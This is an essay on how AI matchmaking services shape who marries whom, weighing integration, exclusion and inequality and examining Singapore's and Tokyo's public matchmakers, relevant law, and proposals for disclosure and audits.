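Avoiding prejudice and finding community require different designs. Someone who wants to avoid prejudice may not need a race filter if the service can identify people who would welcome them. Hutson describes a badge on the dating app DaddyHunt that shows a user is open to dating someone of any HIV status. A matchmaker could ask similar questions privately and use the answers when making introductions, although some people would answer dishonestly. These questions would not help someone who wants a partner with the same language, faith or experience of belonging to a minority. According to Global Dating Insights, Hutson and colleagues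 thought it would be inappropriate to encourage a conservative Jewish user to date outside the religion.

A reasonable design would let people state such requirements and would follow them, but would not infer them for people who haven't stated them. Members of the majority could state them too, so some exclusion would remain.

### From introduction to marriage

The effect of even a successful nudge might fade before anyone marries. In the simulation, users who had come to care less about race on the site cared more again once they dated offline, where the norms were different. In Japan, more likes did not lead to more messages, let alone marriages.

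But even if many couples from different groups never marry, introducing more of them can still raise the share of marriages between groups. Suppose a small bonus raises the share of introductions between groups from 33% to 43%, as in the earlier example, and these pairs are only two-thirds as likely to marry as same-group pairs. The share of marriages between groups rises from 25% to about 34%. If the pairs added by the bonus are only half as likely to marry as the other mixed pairs, the share still rises to about 31%. These figures apply only to couples who meet through the matchmaker, and no experiment has yet followed such introductions as far as marriage.

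## Whether aggregate effects should count against individual preferences

A matchmaker can change who marries whom across a city while making each user's matches only slightly worse. Whether it should do so depends on who could reasonably complain about the marriage pattern that would otherwise form.

Three groups could object to the aggregate effects of matching. Matches may harm third parties who had no part in them, such as children with fewer chances. People whom many users reject may be excluded. And users themselves may each get the partner they wanted but regret the society that all those matches produced.

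Complaints about sorting and complaints about exclusion don't always apply to the same town. If Catholics marry only Catholics and atheists marry only atheists, a town is completely sorted by religion, but everyone may have a partner. Another town may have many mixed couples while its disabled residents hardly ever get a date.

Whether a child can complain about a matchmaker's effects depends on whether the child would have existed without it. Suppose a matchmaker introduces Ann to Xavier, and without it she would have had children with Yusuf. Her children with Xavier can't say that the other match would have given them a better start, because they would not have been born. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). But a boy whose parents met before the matchmaker opened can complain if more of his classmates now have two graduate parents,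 because he faces stiffer competition for the same university places.

People who are repeatedly rejected can object to whatever makes rejections fall on the same people, but not to any individual's refusal. In The Nation's *Desire in Our Times*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan denies that anyone has a right to be desired, since someone else would then have a duty to have sex with them. She adds that racism, ableism and other forms of oppression partly determine who is considered desirable. A matchmaker can also contribute to this pattern of rejection.

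### How faithful agents can leave everyone worse off

Users can regret the overall result even if the matchmaker makes no mistakes. Suppose the single people in a city will form N couples. Each user can ask for a partner from their own group or leave the group open. Asking is worth b to the user, and living in an integrated city instead of a fully sorted one is worth v. One match moves the city only 1/N of the way from sorted to integrated. An agent that faithfully weighs both wishes will therefore ask for a similar partner whenever:

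b > v/N

Suppose N is 50,000, b is $100 and v is $1,000. One match then changes the city's value to the user by two cents. The table shows a user's gain relative to having an open match in a fully sorted city.

| This user's choice | Everyone else asks for similarity | Everyone else leaves the group open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a similar partner | $100 | About $1,100 |
| Leave the group open | About $0 | $1,000 |

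Asking pays about $100 more whatever other people do, so every agent asks. Everyone ends up with $100 instead of the $1,000 they could have had. A user acting alone would leave the group open only if an integrated city were worth more than $5 million to them.

Nearly all the benefit of an open match goes to other people. The match costs the couple $200 and gives two cents to each of 100,000 people, or $2,000 in total. Overfishing poses the same problem, because each crew keeps its catch but shares the damage with the whole fleet.

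The dollar figures are invented, and v may be small for some aggregate effects. Even strict sorting by education would raise income inequality only slightly, so a user who cares about inequality has little to gain from a change in matching. Someone who cares about racial or religious division might reasonably set v much higher. The service also has to be large for its users to gain more than they give up. If it arranged only a tenth of the city's matches, leaving the group open for all its users would give each of them $100 worth of integration, exactly what they gave up. AI matchmakers in 2026 are far smaller than that.

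### Whether faithful service includes wishes about society

An individually aligned matchmaker follows the user's own preferences, including any wish to live in an integrated city. If the matchmaker weighs that wish only by how much the user's own match would affect the city, the wish counts for almost nothing and has no effect on the recommendation. The user would be right to feel that the matchmaker had misunderstood the wish.

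The matchmaker could instead ask, "Would you want us to leave the group open for everyone, including you?" A user who says yes gives up b and gains v, so the question measures the wish properly. It is also harder to answer for show than a question about whether integration is good. If all users say yes, a matchmaker that follows their answer serves each of them better than one that grants their separate requests. Such a matchmaker has no hidden aim, because the users chose the rule.

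A personal agent that works for one user can't do this alone, however faithful it is. At most, it could tell its user about the problem and offer to join a pledge that takes effect once enough people sign. In the example, signers do better than in the fully sorted city once more than 10% of matches are open, because 10% of $1,000 is the $100 they give up. But people who don't sign get the same integrated city and keep their $100, so the pledge might never attract enough signatures.

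Users will also disagree about how much the rule matters. A member of a small faith may value a partner who shares it at far more than $100, so a rule that most users barely mind could be a great loss to her. I would let such a user opt out, even though every exemption weakens the rule.

A more serious objection is that some people want a segregated society. In *Intimate Discrimination* (2009), Emens quotes an American essay from 1860 warning that if Black people became acquaintances of white people, they would soon become their husbands and wives. A matchmaker that counts every wish about other people's marriages has to count the wish to prevent interracial ones. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that preferences about what other people should have shouldn't count in the same way as preferences about one's own life. A pledge partly avoids the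 problem because it changes only the matches of those who sign. Anyone who wants to go further needs a reason for integration that doesn't depend on how many people want it.

### Integration as a democratic ideal

Elizabeth Anderson gives such a reason in *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), which concerns race in the United States. According to Krishnamurthy's *Anderson on Democratic Ideals and Racial Integration*, Anderson thinks democracy needs citizens from all walks of life to interact as equals. Such interaction helps them pool what they know, hold one another to account and treat one another with equal regard. Anderson wants integration throughout civil society, but in intimate life only "on voluntary terms". Her argument therefore supports introducing people across groups much more clearly than it supports any target for marriages between groups.

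Some critics think integration places too great a burden on the people it is meant to help. Shrage (2020), in *Rethinking the Integration Paradigm of Racial Justice*, reports the philosopher Iris Young's objection that housing integration programs disrupt the lives of the excluded group. Matthew (2021), in *Racial Integration and the Problem of Relational Devaluation*, argues that Black people should reject integration to protect themselves and out of solidarity. Sundstrom (2013), reviewing Anderson's book, finds that it gives too little priority to communities' own decisions.

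This worry is more serious for marriage than for housing. If a group makes up 10% of a town and all its members marry outsiders, only one in nine members of the majority has a mixed marriage, but there are no longer any couples in which both spouses belong to the minority. The best reply is that people can easily decline an introduction, unlike a school closure or a forced move. *Toward a reconciliation of integration and racial solidarity* also argues, against Anderson, that integration can develop over time and make room for strong racial solidarity. A matchmaker could apply this idea by introducing people across groups by default and helping anyone who asks for a partner from their own group.

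It is also uncertain how much each mixed couple advances equality. Emens cites studies in which interracial friendships improved racial attitudes, and a little evidence that interracial dating does too. But Rice University's *Interracial relationships don’t always make people less racist* describes a review by the sociologists Jenifer Bratter and Mary Campbell, who found that discriminatory tendencies can persist among people with a partner of another race.

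### Fair access to intimacy

Other writers start with the people who are left out. In *Sexual Racism* (2015), Bedi argues that the opportunity for a mutual romantic relationship is a primary good, the philosopher John Rawls's term for something people want whatever else they want. Nearly everyone seeks intimacy, it supports self-respect, and money can't reliably buy it. Bedi concludes that if justice covers the distribution of jobs and income, it should cover this opportunity too.

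Bedi then argues that race limits the opportunity unfairly. OkCupid calculated match scores from users' answers to questions, without considering race or looks. The average scores were about the same across racial groups, but reply rates differed. White men had the highest, and Black women and Asian men had some of the lowest. Bedi concludes that race itself affected who got replies, and that it is unjust to rank partners in ways that reinforce racial hierarchy or stereotypes.

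One could object that people also reject partners for being short, and nobody calls that unjust. Bedi answers that no government ever segregated schools by height. This reply works for race, but Bedi's argument gives little reason to object to sorting by education, because a user who wants a fellow graduate isn't repeating a history of legal segregation. That objection has to rest on the effects on third parties or on users' own regret.

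Even for race, Bedi rejects coercion, because people can't switch desire on and off and the choice of a partner is too central to who they are for the state to control. Bedi would instead stop dating sites from offering searches by race, though users could still ignore whomever they liked.

Kugelberg (2025), in *Dating Apps and the Digital Sexual Sphere*, develops a broader theory of what people owe one another in this part of life. Kugelberg describes three claims:

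- **Noninterference:** others should not harm, coerce or disrespect us.
- **Equal standing:** nobody should count as generally unfit to be anyone's partner. I may not want to date Amy, but I should be able to see that someone else might.
- **Choice improvement:** others should improve our options when this isn't unreasonably costly for them. If Bella wants a short relationship and everyone around her wants marriage, she is admired and left in peace but still lacks good options.

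None of these claims is a right to sex, and none requires anyone to consider a particular person. But Kugelberg thinks dating companies must not undermine the claims, because the companies control so much of how people meet. They also can't avoid influencing who meets whom, since any app must show profiles in some order. Even listing people by the date they joined would favor long-standing members.

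Kugelberg answers the free-market objection that people choose to join an app and can leave. She argues that a dating app is useless without many other users, that rival apps copy one another, and that apps change dating even for people who never use them. She tentatively extends the argument to everyone who matches people professionally, which would include AI matchmakers.

Kugelberg's theory strongly supports the complaint about exclusion. It applies much less to inequality between households, because the claims she describes belong to people looking for partners. A matchmaker could satisfy all three claims and still pair graduates only with graduates, and it might even have to if that improved their options.

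### Who meets whom was never left to chance

Emens describes two imaginary cities to show how governments influence love without telling anyone whom to marry. Janet, a lawyer who uses a wheelchair, lives in a city where buses, restaurants and most homes are accessible. She meets John, and they go dancing and visit friends together. Then she moves to a city full of steps and broken lifts. She meets Tim, but they can't attend dinner parties together, his friends wonder whether to invite him, and the state would withdraw her personal assistance if they married. Janet's chances of a lasting relationship are very different in the two cities.

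Emens makes the same point about schools and neighborhoods. Governments helped segregate them and so affected which "accidents" of meeting could happen. Exclusion from intimate relationships also limits access to the contacts and job opportunities that families pass on. It may also affect health. Married people tend to live longer and be less depressed, although a review Emens cites found no evidence that marriage was the cause.

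Yet Emens opposes regulating individual choices. Emens argues that lawsuits over romantic rejection would be absurd, and that people would learn to hide their prejudices, making prejudiced people harder to avoid. Emens also argues that a tax benefit for marrying a disabled person would suggest that such a marriage needs compensation. Governments should, in Emens's view, remove burdens on existing interracial couples, such as housing discrimination, but not encourage new ones, partly because members of a subordinated group may have good reasons to marry one another.

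This position separates the structure of society, which governments may reform, from personal choice, which they should leave alone. An AI matchmaker involves both, because it affects whom people meet, as a school or neighborhood does, but does so by acting on their preferences. Emens discussed a version of this problem in 2009. She was inclined to let courts stop a dating site from excluding a whole group, but doubted that governments should control which searches users can run, and left the question open.

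### Freedom and its limits

Bedi and Emens both accept the strongest opposing argument, that people must be free to choose their intimate partners. That freedom doesn't entitle anyone to software that screens out everyone else, though a matchmaker that refuses to introduce someone to the partners she wants may seem to violate it. Bedi's proposed ban on racial searches relies on this difference between being free to choose a partner and being entitled to software that filters the candidates.

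The difference matters less as searching gets harder. A user who has to look through 20 profiles to find someone she wants still has a real choice. If a member of a small minority has to look through 2,000, her freedom to choose is of little use to her. Whether a design respects users' freedom therefore depends partly on how much searching it requires, and the same design can respect the majority's freedom but not a minority's.

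Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), objected to any theory of justice that requires a fixed pattern of distribution. Suppose a society distributes money in the way we think is ideal, and then a million people each freely pay 25 cents to watch a basketball star. Their choices break the pattern, and restoring it would require constantly interfering in what people do. By the same reasoning, a city that wanted 30% of marriages to be mixed would have to keep interfering with couples who had done nothing wrong.

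Nozick also discussed marriage, imagining 26 women and 26 men who all agree on how desirable each member of the other sex is. The top pair marry, then the next, until the last two are left with each other. Nozick argued that the last pair's marriage is still voluntary, because the others only exercised their own rights. He also thought that a suitor rejected for a cleverer, better-looking rival clearly could not complain of unfairness.

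I find Nozick's argument convincing against quotas and against breaking up matches that people have already chosen. It is much weaker against changing who gets introduced, because two people who haven't been introduced haven't yet chosen each other, so no free choice is undone. The argument also assumes a just starting point, which is hard to claim for who meets whom, given the history of segregation.

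Another worry is that the matchmaker would be using people's relationships as a means to social goals. Someone who discovers that a date was arranged to reduce segregation may feel enlisted in a social program. The other person may feel worse, especially if he was chosen to represent his race. But companies already arrange dates to earn money, and few users mind if the date is good. It seems wrong to arrange a bad date for the sake of society, or to hide the reason for a date. If two people know about the policy, accept it and have a good chance of liking each other, the matchmaker isn't treating them merely as a means.

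If the concern is inequality, governments have better tools. By Eika and colleagues' estimate, a 5% tax with the revenue shared equally among households would reduce inequality by about as much as ending all sorting by education, without anyone having to date differently. Better schools could also help children regardless of how their parents met. Governments may fail to adopt such policies, but one that can't pass a modest tax is unlikely to win support for managing introductions. A stronger objection is that money can't remedy every complaint. A tax rebate doesn't help someone whom everyone overlooks find a partner, or help people meet neighbors they would never otherwise know.

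### What parents may do for their children

James Fishkin, in *Justice, Equal Opportunity, and the Family* (1983), described a conflict between three principles that many people hold:

- **Merit:** jobs and university places should go to the best qualified.
- **Equal life chances:** a child's prospects should not depend on the family they are born into.
- **Family autonomy:** parents should be free to help their children develop.

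As long as families are unequal, a society cannot let parents help their children, select students on merit, and give every child an equal chance all at once. If parents can help their children and universities choose the best qualified, children from advantaged families will win more of the places. To equalize chances, society would have to stop choosing on merit or restrict what parents do.

Partner choice makes the conflict sharper. In Fernández and Rogerson's model, a child with one college-educated parent has a 63% chance of going to college. If two such mixed couples re-pair by education, the chance becomes 81% for the college-educated couple's children and 30% for the other couple's. This gap opens even if the parents do nothing else differently. But Fishkin's trilemma doesn't imply that we should interfere with partner choice. Choosing someone to have children with is more personal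 than choosing a child's school, so a society willing to limit family autonomy should look at schools and inheritance first.

In *Family Values* (2014), Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift decide which kinds of partiality to protect by asking whether an activity is important to a loving relationship between parent and child. Reading bedtime stories is, even though it gives the child an advantage. Parents have a much weaker claim to buy a place at an elite school, because doing so is mostly not important to the relationship.

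Their theory concerns parents and children, but one can extend it to partners. Wanting someone who enjoys talking about books is part of wanting a good relationship, even if it often leads graduates to each other. Wanting a second high salary so that one's children can outcompete others has a weaker claim to protection. A matchmaker shouldn't judge its users' motives in this way, and most people's motives are mixed. But it can ask what a user hopes to find in a graduate. If she wants good conversation, it can look for that and include people who read widely but never went to university. The user then gets what she wanted, and the matchmaker adds less to the division between families.

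### Steering and declining to amplify

Objections to managing people's choices apply most strongly to steering users toward partners they want less. A matchmaker can also decline to amplify a preference, by letting users act on it themselves and not enforcing it more strictly than they would.

In an earlier example, everyone in the town said that education didn't matter but favored dates whose education matched their own. If the matchmaker ignored education, 80% of couples had the same education, and if it always proposed the match most likely to succeed, all of them did. Ignoring education doesn't steer anyone. People's own decisions still produce a good deal of sorting, but the matchmaker doesn't make it complete.

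Declining to amplify a tendency can mean more dates for the user, however. Forming a couple took 2.5 dates without the stricter method and 1.6 with it. A user could fairly say that the matchmaker had a way to save her an evening and didn't use it. Declining to amplify isn't neutral either, as Kugelberg's point about ordering profiles shows. But it is easier to defend than steering because it leaves the decision to her. The matchmaker can still act on the tendency if she learns about it and asks.

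A user's request to exclude people of a particular race is the hardest case. Following it helps her carry out a choice she is free to make, but it also adds to the exclusion that Bedi and Kugelberg describe. Refusing all such requests would hurt minority users who want to find one another. I think the complaint about exclusion justifies not suggesting or inferring such a filter, but it doesn't justify secretly ignoring a clear request, so a service that won't follow one should tell the user.

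### Whether the existing pattern deserves to be the baseline

To say that a matchmaker "amplifies" or "widens" a division, we need a baseline, which is usually the couples who form now. In the imaginary town, 70 of 100 couples matched on education before the matchmaker arrived, so a rise to 100 looks like damage and a fall to 50 looks like progress.

But the 70 has no special moral significance. It partly reflects who could afford to live where and which schools people attended. As Emens argues, people's preferences may also have formed under segregation and outlasted it. Keeping the old number would preserve the effects of those housing, schooling and segregation patterns just because they came first.

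Random pairing is useful for measurement but is no better as an ideal, since hardly anyone wants a random spouse. Emens also points out that nobody can determine an optimal amount of mixing. Another possible standard is what people would choose if they had grown up in a fair society, but no matchmaker can know that.

It makes more sense to ask whether anyone has reason to complain about a matchmaker than how much it changes dating and marriage patterns. A matchmaker that helps members of a scattered faith find one another might raise their rate of same-faith marriage from 10% to 100%, perhaps without wronging anyone. If it gives Black women as few introductions as dating sites always have, they have strong reason to object even though the statistics stay the same.

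## Who could weigh the aggregate effects

Anyone acting on such complaints would need knowledge of how matchmaking is changing who marries whom, a reason to care, and some right to decide for other people. Companies have most of the knowledge and governments have the best claim to decide, but each has given the other reason for caution by how it has used its position.

### Leaving it to no one

Nobody is currently responsible for weighing the aggregate effects of matchmaking. Online dating became the most common way for American couples to meet, and no company had to report what happened to marriages. Hwang et al. and Ershov et al. had to measure platform use indirectly, and their results on race point in different directions. If AI matchmaking changed marriages, researchers would probably notice late and disagree about the cause.

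Doing nothing is reasonable for someone worried only about income inequality, because even complete sorting by education would have only a small effect on it. Doing nothing is harder to defend to people whom a service rarely introduces to anyone, because they are being harmed now. Whoever decides how the software treats a blank answer about race is already making a choice for many users.

### Users

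Users know what they want but can't see the overall pattern. Suppose half the people on a service are graduates, and a matchmaker introduces a woman to five graduates in a row. She can't tell whether it is filtering by education, because if 100,000 users each got five random introductions, about 3,100 of them would meet only graduates.

Users could tell a matchmaker what sort of society they want, but one person's wish would have almost no effect unless the matchmaker applied it to many people, so users would need a way to decide together. From 2009 to 2012, Facebook let users vote on changes to its policies, but a result was binding only if 30% of users took part. About 670,000 people voted in the last vote, fewer than one user in a thousand. Most opposed the changes, but Facebook made them anyway, including one that ended the voting. Users of a dating service would have even less reason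 to vote, since most hope to leave soon.

A service could instead choose a panel of users by lot, pay them for their time and show them statistics that individual users never see. The panel would have to be fairly large to include small minorities. If a minority makes up 5% of users, more than half of 12-person panels would have no member from it (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54), while almost all 100-person panels would have at least one. Even on a panel of 100, the minority's five or so members could easily lose a vote on whether people in their group may search for each other, so the service should not let a majority vote block such requests.

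A panel would have a good claim to decide how the service treats its own users, but a weaker claim to speak for outsiders, such as other people's children.

### Matchmaking companies

A matchmaking company knows whom it introduced and who turned whom down, and it can quickly change who meets whom by altering a default. But after a couple leaves, it won't learn whether they married, what they earn or how their children do unless they report back.

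Companies have already made decisions of this kind. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Grindr announced that it would remove its ethnicity filter. Match Group kept such filters on some of its apps and argued that they help members of minorities find each other. In 2022, Hwang and colleagues found that Match.com, Hinge and OkCupid still had race filters. Both positions are defensible, but without figures on matches before and after a filter is removed, outsiders can't tell which policy served minority users better.

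Bumble long required women to write first in heterosexual matches, so one company's rule determined who approached whom for millions of people. It dropped the requirement in August 2026. Sataua reports that in an internal 2024 survey, 66% of 2,267 American women on the app said they preferred men to initiate. Bumble's revenue had also fallen 15% in a year. A company in that position is unlikely to keep a rule its customers dislike just because it might be good for society.

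Companies mostly describe their new products in terms of the individual user's experience. Bumble's Whitney Wolfe Herd promised "fewer, better, and more considered signals" and told analysts the company was not aiming for "an AI-driven experience". Tinder plans to offer local events in 75 cities by the end of 2026, including trivia nights and ceramics classes. Such events could affect marriage patterns too, because only people who attend the same class can meet there.

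A matchmaking company sometimes has a financial reason to help users who are left out. If it finds no introductions for a tenth of its users, it will probably lose their subscriptions. But it loses no money when the couples it matches make household incomes less equal, so it has little reason to study that effect.

### Developers of general AI models

Someone could also look for a partner through a general AI agent, either one the platform supplies or one they bring themselves. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) examines how agents that search and negotiate for people could change markets. It calls a platform's agent a "bowling-shoe" agent, after the shoes a bowling alley provides.

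A dating service that supplies the agent can see what all its users asked for and whom they accepted, and it can steer them toward whatever earns it money. An agent that the user brings carries the same instructions from one service to the next, and each service learns only what the agent shares. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents that users bring to follow their users' wishes more closely than agents that platforms supply, though platforms may slow down or block outside agents.

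Agents that serve individuals more faithfully could make aggregate effects harder to see. If most people brought their own agents, dating services would no longer know why users accept or reject each other. The developer of a popular agent might infer some of the pattern in these choices from its users' conversations, but it would see only one side of many matches and would have to analyze very private exchanges.

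They could also make those effects harder to manage. Shahidi and colleagues want regulators to protect users' ability to take an agent from one service to another. That would weaken rules that users had agreed on as much as it would weaken a company's power to steer people for profit. For example, if a service introduced people from different groups to each other by default, a personal agent could filter those introductions before its user saw them.

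Developers have a clearer responsibility for errors that many agents share. Hadfield and Koh explain that AI shopping agents' mistakes do little to distort prices if each shopper is small relative to the market and the mistakes are independent and average out. Mistakes in the same direction don't cancel. Similarly, if a matchmaking model overestimates how much people care about caste, every service built on it may repeat the error, and the developer is best placed to correct it for all of them.

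Developers' published principles for their models are relevant but general. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and asking which way of responding would be best overall. When a user asks for "someone educated", this could mean considering what would happen if the model read the phrase as "graduates only" for everyone who used it. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, forbids a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, which seems to rule out secretly favoring mixed couples. Neither principle settles how much sorting is too much, and a company that serves dozens of countries has little standing to decide that for any of them.

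### Singapore's attempt to pair graduates

Singapore's government openly tried to change who married whom. Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew warned in 1983 that the country's talent pool would shrink because too many educated women stayed single and childless, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government of Singapore Tries Its Hand at Matchmaking to Boost Its Population*. Many men preferred wives less educated than themselves, and many women wanted to marry upward. Lee believed strongly in eugenics, according to *Parliamentary General Election 1984*, an account of the election that followed.

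Singapore's government set up the Social Development Unit in January 1984 to introduce graduates to one another. At first, it served only public-sector employees. TheHomeGround Asia's *Feminist flashpoints in Singapore* describes the measures that accompanied it. Graduate mothers with at least three children got priority in enrolling them at the primary school of their choice. The government instead offered S$10,000 for sterilization to women under 30 who had not passed any O-level school exams.

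The measures caused an uproar. openDemocracy's *Regulating sexual citizenship in Singapore* calls them "clearly elitist". In the December 1984 election, the ruling party's share of the vote fell from 77.7% to 64.8%, and *Parliamentary General Election 1984* says the policy for graduate mothers was believed to be a major reason. The government soon withdrew the school priority but kept the matchmaking. It added a second agency for people who had finished high school and later a third for those who had not. Critics objected that this still separated people by education. The state had in effect built an education filter into its matchmaking that users couldn't turn off.

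The graduate unit probably caused only a small part of the rise in marriages between graduates that officials pointed to. The number of couples in which both partners were graduates rose from 704 in 1984 to 1,643 in 1991, and more than half of graduate men were marrying graduates, up from 38% in 1983, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Singapore Plays Cupid--and It’s Paying Off*. When the third agency opened, the graduate unit claimed credit for just over 570 marriages. That was roughly a tenth of the graduate couples who had married since the unit began, assuming the number of such couples rose steadily. A growing number of women graduates would also have raised the figures without any matchmaking.

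*Singles to get more matchmaking help* (Tan, 2009) reports that Singapore's matchmaking agencies for graduates and non-graduates merged in January 2009, creating a single database of about 90,000 people. The merged agency closed in November 2023. Singapore's fertility rate fell to a record low of 0.87 children per woman in 2025.

Singapore's government had more authority than any dating company and collected figures on the marriages it wanted to change. But it used both to increase marriage between people with similar education, which people worried about inequality would want a government to reduce. Voters could punish the government at the polls, which a dating app's users can't do to a company, but the ruling party still won 77 of the 79 seats.

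### Tokyo's official matchmaker

Tokyo's government wants more marriages and births, but has not said it wants particular kinds of couples. It launched its app, Tokyo Enmusubi, in September 2024. Applicants must prove they are single, pass an online interview and declare they want to marry. They then answer a questionnaire about their values and preferences, and AI recommends partners.

By the end of June 2026, the app had about 16,000 members, out of some 36,000 applicants, and had led to 265 marriages, according to The Star's *Hundreds of singles find true love using AI matchmaker* (2026). News On Japan's *Tokyo Spends Big on Matchmaking* reports that it had about 17,000 members and 337 marriages by the end of September. The city budgeted about 700 million yen for the app and its other matchmaking programs in fiscal 2026, more than double the previous year's amount.

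Sim (2026), in *Tokyo reverses baby bust with AI matchmaking and generous subsidies*, reports that Tokyo's births rose by 857 in 2025, the first increase in ten years, and that marriages rose by 3,040. The app can explain very little of this, despite the headline. All the marriages it had produced by mid-2026 equal less than a tenth of the 2025 increase in marriages. It added 72 marriages between July and September, a rate of about 290 a year, or 0.4% of the 79,481 marriages registered in Tokyo in 2025. Childcare subsidies and other changes must account for nearly all of any real turnaround.

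The app's design could still affect who pairs with whom among its users. Before the launch, Unseen Japan's *Tokyo’s New Dating App Wants All Your Personal Information* reported that users would have to document their incomes and that profiles would show income, education, occupation and height. Tokyo's governor, Yuriko Koike, defended the requirement, saying that people consider income when they plan a marriage. The editor of a website about dating apps countered that men with little or no income generally don't find matches. Verifying incomes protects users from lies, but it also makes it easier for everyone to pursue the same high earners.

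Kyoto's public matchmaking service does not require members to report their incomes, because that would shrink "the pool of options", a spokesperson told Unseen Japan. Two Japanese governments that both want more marriages thus made opposite choices about a trait that matters for inequality, apparently for practical reasons. Kyoto has also hired a private company, Tameny, to run its marriage support center using Tameny's AI matching system, according to Washinmura's *Tameny Inc. Awarded Contract to Operate 'Kyoto Marriage Support Center'* (2026). A government that relies on a contractor may not know how the matching works unless the contract requires the company to explain it.

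Koike told Sim that marriage is "entirely a matter of individual choice", and nobody has to use the app. That makes the program much easier to defend than Singapore's early measures. But in a 2025 survey by the city, more than half of respondents didn't know about its matchmaking, and voters can't hold officials to account for a program they haven't heard of. A government that judges success by the number of marriages also has no reason to check whether spouses' incomes are becoming more alike.

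### What the law covers

Discrimination law mainly affects whom a matchmaking service accepts as a customer. In 2008, eHarmony, which then matched only men with women, settled a complaint under New Jersey's discrimination law by agreeing to launch a service for same-sex couples. American law protects people's choices about whom to live with much more strongly. In 2012, a federal appeals court held that the Fair Housing Act does not apply to choosing a roommate, partly because relationships within the home are private. Courts would surely protect the choice of a spouse at least as strongly, but this doesn't settle whether a company may offer a race filter.

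An American government that ran its own matchmaker would have less freedom than a company. Courts allow officials to treat people differently by race only in rare cases, so a public service probably couldn't favor interracial introductions, even for good reasons.

The European Union has more rules for data and algorithms, but few of them concern the pattern of matches.

| EU law | What it requires of a matchmaker | What it leaves out |
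|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (2016) | Usually explicit consent to use data on ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation | Which couples form |
| Digital Services Act (2022) | Online platforms, except small ones, must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations | Audits, assessments of risks to society and data access for researchers apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
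| AI Act (2024) | No use of biometric data, such as facial features, to infer a person's race, religion or sexual orientation | Dating is not on the list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and credit |
| Product Liability Directive (2024) | Compensation for harm such as injury or property damage from defective software | Changes in marriage patterns |

The Digital Services Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' information to the public. A conventional app that shows profiles to anyone who joins probably qualifies, but a matchmaker that privately describes one person to another might argue that it doesn't. Most start-ups would be small enough to be exempt from the duty anyway. The AI Act treats software that infers emotions from biometric data as high-risk. A service that analyzed users' voices, as Known does, might fall under that rule in Europe.

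A matchmaker could comply with all these laws and still introduce graduates only to graduates. The wider duties that the Digital Services Act places on very large platforms come closest to covering aggregate effects, but the European Commission's list of those platforms included no dating service as of 2025.

### Publishing, access, audits and settings

Governments could require services to disclose their effects without telling them whom to introduce. The simplest rule would have them publish a few totals each year. For users who stated no preference about education, a service could report how many pairs would match on education if people were paired at random, how many of its actual introductions matched, and how many matched among the pairs in which both people said yes. The table shows two invented services.

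| Share with the same education | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of users | 50% | 50% |
| Introductions | 78% | 50% |
| Pairs in which both said yes | 80% | 80% |

The couples look the same at both services, but the matchmaker did nearly all the sorting at service A, while users did it themselves at service B. Only service A is deciding something its users didn't ask it to decide. Such totals would reveal little about any individual as long as the groups were large. But the company would collect the data and might choose definitions that make it look good, so the rules would have to specify the traits and categories.

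Researchers with access to individual records could answer questions that totals can't, such as whether introductions lead to marriage and what happens to household incomes. This access also carries the greatest risk to privacy, because dating data can reveal someone's sexuality or health, and companies have not always protected it. Norway's data protection authority fined Grindr 65 million kroner in 2021 for sharing users' data with advertisers without valid consent. Researchers should therefore work inside a secure system that lets them analyze the records but not remove them.

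An independent audit could test the software directly. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have had an independent bias audit within the past year and to publish a summary. An auditor of a matchmaker could submit pairs of profiles that differ only in caste or education, state no preference about either, and compare the suggested partners. The auditor should do this on a copy of the system, since fake profiles on a live service would waste real users' time. Such an audit could reveal a biased default before it affects many couples, but not what users do after they meet.

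Japan already has an outside certification scheme for dating apps, which representatives described at a meeting that the Tokyo Metropolitan Government (2024) organized with the marriage industry. The scheme covers company conduct and the removal of bad users, but certifiers could add a test of how the matching treats different groups.

A matchmaker could let each user choose whether it follows only what they have said or also learns from their reactions. This respects people's differences better than one rule for everyone, but many will never open the settings, just as most online daters in Hwang and colleagues' survey had never used a race filter. Whoever chooses the default would still decide for most users, and the published totals would show its effect.

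Public matchmakers could publish such figures without waiting for a law. If Tokyo's app works as planned, the city has documentation of its members' incomes and knows their education. With 337 marriages, it could estimate the share of couples with the same level of education to within about five percentage points. It could compare that share with the shares among pairs the app introduced and among random pairs of members, and report the results alongside the number of weddings.
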